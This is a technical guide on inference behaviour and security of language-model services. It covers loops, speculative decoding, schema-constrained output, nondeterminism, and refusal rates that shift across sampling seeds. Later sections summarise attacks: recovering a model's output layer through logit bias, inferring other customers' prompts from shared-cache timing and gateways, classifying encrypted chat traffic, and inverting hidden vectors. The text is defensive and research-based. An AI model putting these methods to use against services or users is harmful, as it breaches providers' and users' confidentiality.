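A reply can end with the closing control token, at the length limit, or at a stop string chosen by the operator. The closing token has a probability in each round, like every other token. If that probability were the same in every round, the average length would be 1 divided by it, or 200 tokens at 0.5% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Top-p can also discard the closing token, which then cannot end the reply in that round.

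A model can continue generating text after it should have stopped. In *Regression*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that GPT-5.5 was adding a nearly identical second copy to its opening replies. The bill included the extra tokens, so the model had apparently generated the copy, rather than the website displaying the text twice.

OpenAI advises developers to control length with a cap on output tokens, clear instructions and stop sequences. If a normal reply takes 1,000 tokens, one that runs to 262,144 costs about 262 times as much to generate. A cap limits that cost but doesn't help the model finish. A reasoning model such as the shop's can get stuck in a loop while reasoning and use up the whole allowance before it starts to answer.

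### Repetition loops

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a phrase that has occurred twice can become more likely to occur a third time. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) demonstrates this with a prompt that repeats one sentence. The model's probability for each word of the sentence rose quickly with the number of copies, then levelled off near 1. If each token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.9, the chance of another full copy is 35%. At 0.999 per token, the chance is 99%, so sampling will rarely end the repetition.

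Low temperatures have long made loops more likely. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), the problem eased as models grew and instruction data improved, but returned with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking and second thoughts. These models can also repeat the same argument in different words, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) notes that methods designed for repeated phrases miss such loops.

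Google's Gemma 4 models loop when someone asks for a long factual list. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest model to name the 88 constellations, using the default settings (temperature 0.7, top-k 64 and top-p 0.95). With reasoning off, it looped in seven of eight attempts. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans".

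A common remedy is a repetition penalty $\rho$. For tokens that have already occurred, it usually divides positive logits by $\rho$ and multiplies negative ones by $\rho$. In the example, a penalty of 1.3 would lower the logit of "No" from 3 to about 2.3, and "No" would remain the most likely token. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities before the penalty unchanged, but the penalty would then lower "No" from 13 to 10, level with "Kettles". The same setting can therefore have a much stronger effect in one model than in another.

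Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.15 sometimes helped. With a penalty of 1.30, another Gemma model reached the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task. It started to invent commands because the penalty made the correct ones less likely with each use.

They also tried editing the weights, which in the smallest model meant changing one or two neurons. Across four models, loops on new prompts and seeds fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. The evidence that they had found the right components is weaker, because random edits of the same size did about as well in one model. With longer output limits, the two larger models also failed in another way, spending thousands of tokens rechecking a fact they couldn't recall.

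Hosted models have similar problems, although the evidence comes mostly from individual users. In January 2026, one user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written backspace characters until it reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens, and that Google had billed for all of them (*Gemini 2.5 Pro enters infinite "\b" repetition loop (65k+ tokens billed)*). Another saw Claude Opus 4.6 write "are" about a thousand times in its reasoning (*"are" you chewing my tokens?*). Someone replied in that thread that this was a known issue that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex.

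There is even less evidence for GPT-6, only the bug report of an infinite loop that Tang and colleagues cite in their work on glitch tokens. A single report cannot show how often the loop happens, or whether a glitch token, the sampling settings or something else causes it.

Loops are better documented in a different model, the small Qwen3.5-0.8B. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of Qwen's weights. Before the edit, Qwen repeated itself up to a limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of 500 maths problems, and afterwards on 33.1%. Its score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the unedited model already scored 44% to 52% with its reasoning turned off, so the edit mostly helped by reducing the loops and did little to improve its mathematics.

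The shop can detect simple loops while the model is still writing. Lazaridis and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the text, or when four consecutive lines have the same content. When human reviewers checked 81 outputs blind, 88% of the detector's alarms were correct and it found 82% of the loops. After an alarm, the server could stop the reply and retry once with a different seed.

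### Speculative decoding

Large models are slow partly because they produce one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass, much as it does when it processes a prompt.

Suppose the draft model gives token $x$ a probability of $q(x)$ and the large model gives it $p(x)$. If the draft model proposes $x$, the server accepts it with probability

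$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If the server rejects the token, it also discards the later guesses and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0,\, p(x) - q(x))$. The table shows how this works for the four tokens at temperature 1.

| Token | Large model $p$ | Draft model $q$ | Accepted | Added by replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
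| Sorry | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Yes | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Kettles | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

A token's total probability of being output always equals $p$. It is output through acceptance with probability $q \cdot \min(1, p/q)$, which is the smaller of $p$ and $q$. For tokens that the draft model underrates, this falls short of $p$ by $p - q$. These shortfalls add up to the probability that the server rejects a guess, here 18%, and the replacement rule divides that 18% among the underrated tokens in proportion to their shortfalls, so each token gets exactly the probability it was missing.

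If the server accepted 82% of guesses at every position, four guesses would yield about 3.5 tokens per pass of the large model. A poor or malicious draft model reduces speed but not accuracy. This holds only if the server itself draws each guess from the $q$ it uses in the test, and computes $p$ after applying the temperature and the other rules. To run faster, some software accepts more guesses than the exact rule allows. The draft model then influences the reply, so the shop should test the two models together.

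### Forcing a valid structure

The shop might want its software to check the return period in each reply against the official policy. This is easier if the assistant fills in a form, with a number for the days and a text field for the message. A schema describes the form, and grammar-constrained decoding enforces it. Before each choice, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid form and sets all other logits to minus infinity. If $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of each token in it is

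$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j}$$

The result always follows the schema, unless the reply reaches its length limit before the form is complete. The contents can still be wrong. If the correct number of days is 30, a schema that requires only a whole number would also allow 3,000. Limiting the range to 90 would exclude 3,000 but not 60. A text field can contain a false promise or a link to a fake payment page.

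The schema also changes the answer. If it permits only "Yes" and "Kettles" in the example, the probability of "Yes" rises from 9% to 73%. If "Yes" is the only permitted value, it becomes certain, whatever the prompt contains. Whoever writes the schema therefore has more influence over the reply than anyone commenting under the help page. They can put the verdict before the explanation, so that the explanation can't inform the verdict, or provide no way to refuse. Many systems also copy the schema's field names and descriptions into the prompt, where they can work as instructions.

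Even a non-malicious schema can distort a reply, because the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a reply can start with A (90%) or B (10%), and without the mask the model would produce a valid reply 1% of the time after A and every time after B. About 92% of its valid replies would start with B. The mask permits both starts, so 90% of masked replies start with A, and most of those continue with text to which the model assigns a low probability.

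The shop should write its own schemas, treat any that come with third-party tools as untrusted, and include a value such as "unclear" for questions the policy doesn't cover. It should then check the completed form as it would check free text. These steps don't protect against an altered tokenizer file, which can change the words after the software has chosen the tokens.

### Why temperature 0 can still vary

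Greedy decoding involves no random choice, but the same prompt often gives different replies because computers round numbers after each addition. This rounding can make the result depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found that the same prompt can produce different logits mainly because batch sizes vary. Many engineers had blamed GPUs for finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch. An identical batch gives an identical result every time, but a customer can't control how many other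 people are using the server. The number of other requests can therefore alter the last digits of the logits, though the messages in them don't leak into the reply.

Such a small change matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Once one token differs, all later rounds start from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

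When the lab replaced the GPU routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. The popular serving program SGLang added a deterministic mode the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable result. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

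Factors other than batch size can also change a reply. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that replies to requests sent one at a time could change when the server reused stored attention data from an earlier prompt. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the type and number of GPUs and the arithmetic precision changed greedy replies and their accuracy.

A fixed seed doesn't solve this. It makes the software draw the same random numbers, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but the software then applies them to slightly different probabilities. If a token's logit changes by a small amount $\delta$, its probability changes by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the change is 0.0025 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0001 at 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the same pattern on several GPUs, with significant variation for probabilities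 between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1.

A changed reply is therefore weak evidence that someone has tampered with the model. The shop can run its most important tests in deterministic mode on fixed hardware, where any difference needs an explanation. For other tests, it should compare failure rates over many runs.

### Refusals at different settings

Research from 2023 showed that a model may refuse a harmful request at one sampling setting and answer it at another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, retested this on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, and another model labelled the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different labels in different runs. The table shows the share that changed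 label when only the seed varied.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The changes at temperature 0 come partly from the arithmetic. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of the requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The judge model also sometimes gave different labels to identical replies, which explains at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5.

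Many changes were also minor, since the average across the models falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as a refusal. Compliance varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for the 15 requests about self-harm. A higher temperature didn't make the models more harmful overall. They complied least often at 1.0, perhaps because their replies were less coherent.

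Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, based on how well a small sample predicts the most common label. That is reasonable for comparing models but too lenient for security, because an attacker can keep asking and needs only one success. If a model complies 5% of the time, a test with five seeds has a 77% chance of producing only refusals. The shop would need about 60 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the compliance rate is below 5%.

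### A test grid

The shop should test the combinations it actually uses, plus a few that are deliberately worse.

| What to vary | Values | Failures to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Greedy; the live settings; temperature 1 without top-k, top-p or min-p | Facts or refusals that hold at only one setting |
| Seeds | 5 for ordinary questions; 60 for serious failures | Rare wrong answers |
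| Length limit | The live limit; four times as long | Loops, missing answers, replies that don't end |
| Schema | None; the live form; the live form without "unclear" | Valid forms with wrong contents |

The settings, limits and schemas make 18 combinations. Testing each combination on 50 ordinary questions with five seeds per question produces 4,500 replies, and ten harmful requests with 60 seeds each add 10,800. The ordinary questions should include long lists, which tend to cause loops. Seeds have no effect on greedy decoding, so the shop should repeat those runs on an idle server and on a busy one.

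Each log entry should record the token IDs, settings, seed, schema, software version, GPU type, batch size, and whether the server reused cached data. Without these details, the shop may be unable to reproduce a failure that a customer has seen.

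## What scores, timing and caches reveal

An observer attacker changes nothing, but can learn a lot from token scores, response times and the sizes of encrypted packets.

### How scores reveal the size of a model

Each logit is the dot product of a row of E_out with the model's final vector, so the $d$ entries of that vector determine every logit. The table shows this for the four tokens and rows from the earlier kettle example, with $d = 2$.

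| Token | Logit for final vector (2, 1) | Logit for (1, 0) | Logit for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sorry | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kettles | 0 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

The third column of logits is the sum of the first two, because (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0). Every other vector with two entries is also a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 0), so further prompts can only produce combinations of the first two columns. An observer who collects many columns finds that only two are independent and can conclude that $d$ is 2 without seeing E_out or any final vector.

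In general, if $Q$ is the table of logits for many prompts and $H$ is the table of their final vectors, then

$$Q = E_{\text{out}} H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le d$$

The rank is the number of independent columns. For Qwen3.8-27B it cannot exceed 5,120, even though each column has 248,320 entries. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes, and look for a sharp drop after the first $d$ directions.

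The same calculation recovers E_out, but multiplied by an unknown $d \times d$ table. Some ambiguity is unavoidable because different values of E_out can produce the same logits. For example, doubling every number in E_out and halving every final vector would leave all the logits unchanged.

### Extracting part of a commercial model

Commercial services don't publish all their logits. In early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. A customer could use the bias to lift other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, and then correct the returned values for the bias.

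In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on five models with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the right width $d$ for all five.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering E_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
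| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000 and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers often choose powers of two, they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that corrupted outputs had raised the measurement. The guess is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

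Neither attack copies a working model. E_out contains less than 5% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-27B, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning this layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains why the attack stops at this layer. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one earlier table could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal them.

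Customers can also use the pattern to check on a provider. If the logits change but still fit the old pattern, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or only part of the model. If the pattern changes, E_out has changed. Finlayson and colleagues therefore argue that the leak does more good than harm.

OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. If a provider hides log-probabilities but still lets customers set a bias, they can recover the same logits by adjusting the bias until the chosen token changes, at roughly ten times the cost. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs once a provider removes the bias option,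 but customers use that option to block unwanted words and steer replies.

Adding noise to the scores protects E_out better than it protects the width. In a toy model with a width of 64, Khilar found the correct width at every noise level tested, while the error in the recovered E_out grew in proportion to the noise. Rounding the scores should have a similar effect. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changes to the logits designed to hide the rank.

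The shop has little to lose here, because Qwen3.8-27B is public and the website shows customers only text.

### When a shared cache answers too quickly

A server can keep the key-value cache from one request and reuse it for a later one that starts with the same tokens, so the later reply starts sooner. If different customers share the cache, a quick start suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. A company's competitor could use this to check whether a leaked set of instructions is really in use.

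Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a statistical test for such sharing. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. For comparison, the researchers also timed entirely new prompts. They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

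$$D = \max_t \left(F_{\text{repeat}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\right)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of replies that start within $t$ seconds. If 80% of the repeated prompts get a reply within 0.3 seconds but only 15% of the new ones do, the largest gap between the two shares, $D$, is at least 0.65. Gu and colleagues required a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times in each group, a $D$ of slightly under 0.3 meets that requirement.

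Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so only for a model that turns text into vectors. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared the cache only within each customer organisation. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

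The test also showed that OpenAI's vector model reused the cache even when the prompts had different endings. This works only if the computation at each position doesn't depend on later text, so the model must be a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

Reading an unknown prompt is much harder than confirming a guess. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra cached token, and their accuracy fell to chance with very short prompts. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt may have put the text in the cache.

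### How resellers undo the separation

Many developers reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly. When the same requests went through the gateway OpenRouter, all three showed some sharing. OpenRouter uses its own account with each provider, so the provider treats all OpenRouter customers as one. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys.

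Many interfaces now report how many input tokens came from the cache, so timing is no longer the only evidence of a cache hit. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this number to test five open-source gateways. Through each gateway, they sent OpenAI a new prompt from one customer account, then the same prompt from another. In all five, the second request had 1,408 cached tokens, while an unrelated prompt had none. The same problem occurred with Anthropic's models.

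They also recovered text that the attacking account did not know. A second account under their control had sent eight secret words, each chosen from the same list of four (65,536 combinations). The attack got all eight right, and the whole experiment took 258 requests. The conditions were favourable. With 2,048 possible words per position, the same method would need 98,370 requests, and some of their other attempts failed because a request went to a different cache.

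The shop runs its own server, but its customers could still share a cache. Every prompt starts with the same rules, so reusing their cache entries reveals nothing. A fast first token in reply to a question about returns might reveal that someone else recently asked about them, because the software would have retrieved the same help page for both questions. The kettle question adds only about ten tokens, probably too few for a customer to detect by timing. The serving program, vLLM, has a `cache_salt` setting that separates users' cache entries.

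### Reading the rhythm of an encrypted reply

Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but someone on the same network can still record the size and time of each packet. The usual encryption methods add a fixed number of bytes to a message, so the observer can subtract it to get the original length. If each packet contains one token, the reply "No, sorry" might appear as lengths of 2, 1 and 6.

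In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess replies from such lengths. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the model reconstructed 29% of the replies and identified the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives 27% and 53%.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft studied the simpler task of detecting one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

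The classifiers were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models, and the lowest result was 71.2%, on one of Amazon's models.

Conversations about money laundering are much rarer in real traffic than in the test data, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision when the classifier had to find a fifth of the targets. These projections depend on very few observations. For several models, projected precision dropped from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test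 conversations would cause that drop.

Even if none of 2,340 conversations causes a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.13%. At that rate, an observer who finds a fifth of the targets would get about 64 false alarms for each correct alert. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these projections, although they note that an observer could collect more training data or watch the same person over several conversations.

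Speculative decoding can also reveal information. When the draft model predicts several tokens correctly, they arrive close together, so the timing depends on how predictable the text is.

Later work extends the attack to other targets. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six kinds of request was sent with 76.7% accuracy. For groups of cooperating AI agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. These figures are probably optimistic because all the test traffic belonged to one of the classifier's categories, while a real observer would also record traffic that fits none of them.

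### Hiding the rhythm

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them, while some other providers declined to do so. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random length to each packet. The table shows how three defences affected the classifiers' scores for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
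|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models in the same test. But the services for two Qwen2.5 models already sent about four tokens at a time, and the classifiers still scored 99% on those models. A provider therefore has to measure the effect of batching on its own traffic.

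The shop could send each reply in one piece instead of streaming it. An observer would then learn only the reply's total length and how long it took. For a two-sentence answer about a kettle, the customer would hardly notice the wait.

### What hidden vectors reveal about a prompt

A server may store the vectors a model computes, or send them to another machine. These vectors can contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt, even though they look like meaningless numbers.

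Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost always produce different vectors at the last position. If $r(s)$ is that vector for prompt $s$, then with probability 1

$$s \ne s' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad r(s) \ne r(s')$$

A function with this property is called injective. In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's parameters. All the model's operations are smooth in a strict sense, so this distance is either zero for every choice of parameters or zero only on an extremely thin set of choices. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice for which the distance isn't zero. Randomly chosen starting parameters have no chance of landing on the thin set, just as a random point on a page has no chance of landing exactly on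 a given line. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that training does not move the parameters onto the set.

The theorem assumes random starting values, ordinary gradient training, and standard attention in every layer, so it does not cover the 48 linear layers of Qwen3.8-27B. It also assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round. The theorem fails if two tokens have identical rows in E_in, which an attacker could arrange.

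Experiments suggest that rounding usually doesn't give different prompts the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with matching vectors. Storing the weights in 4 bits caused no collisions either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports some collisions when the vectors themselves were rounded to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits. The most similar pairs also became harder to distinguish as prompts grew longer.

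Even if every prompt produces a different vector, an attacker can't necessarily recover the text from it. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method needs the model's weights and the vector at every position in one layer. Because of the causal mask, the method can recover the first token by trying candidates until one produces the matching vector, then move on to the second. The researchers have no efficient method that uses only the last vector.

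On GPT-2 Small, the method recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for each 20-token prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B stored in 4 bits, a ten-token prompt took about nine minutes. At that rate, the shop's full prompt of 1,100 tokens would take about 17 hours. But an attacker who already knows the shop's rules and the public help page would need to recover only the ten or so tokens of the customer's question.

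The key-value cache carries the same risk. Its entries correspond one by one to the prompt's tokens, and some services store them outside the main server, as *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) explains. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the entries from a single layer can be enough to recover the text. Published scores also reveal information about hidden vectors. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a full set of log-probabilities contains everything in the final vector, up to an unknown linear change, and uses this to help recover prompts.

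Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores such vectors is effectively storing the user's words and should follow the same data-protection rules.

### What the defences cost

Separate caches can be the most expensive of these defences. *CachePrune* (2026) points out that they reduce reuse, take more memory and lose much of the speed that caching provides. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost for coding assistants, whose prompts start with thousands of tokens of public instructions. Full separation raised the modelled cost of input tokens to between 2.3 and 3.1 times the original. Sharing the cache for the public instructions, and separating customers only from the first private token onwards, raised it by 1.7% to 2.5%.

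| Defence | Cost | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold scores | Customers can't inspect the model's confidence | Logits, if customers can still set a bias |
| Round scores or add noise | Less useful scores | The model's width |
| Separate caches completely | Up to about three times the input cost for long shared prompts | Reuse within one customer's account |
| Share only the public beginning | About 2% | Private text that someone wrongly marks as public |
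| Pad or batch packets | More data, or text in bursts | Part of the pattern of sizes and times |
| Encrypt stored vectors | Some computing time, and keys to manage | Vectors in memory while the model runs |

The easiest step for the shop is to delete stored caches and vectors as soon as it no longer needs them. Encryption protects a stolen disk or backup, but an attacker on the server can read the vectors in memory after the software decrypts them. Any token IDs in the shop's logs need protection too, because anyone with the public tokenizer can turn them back into the customer's words.
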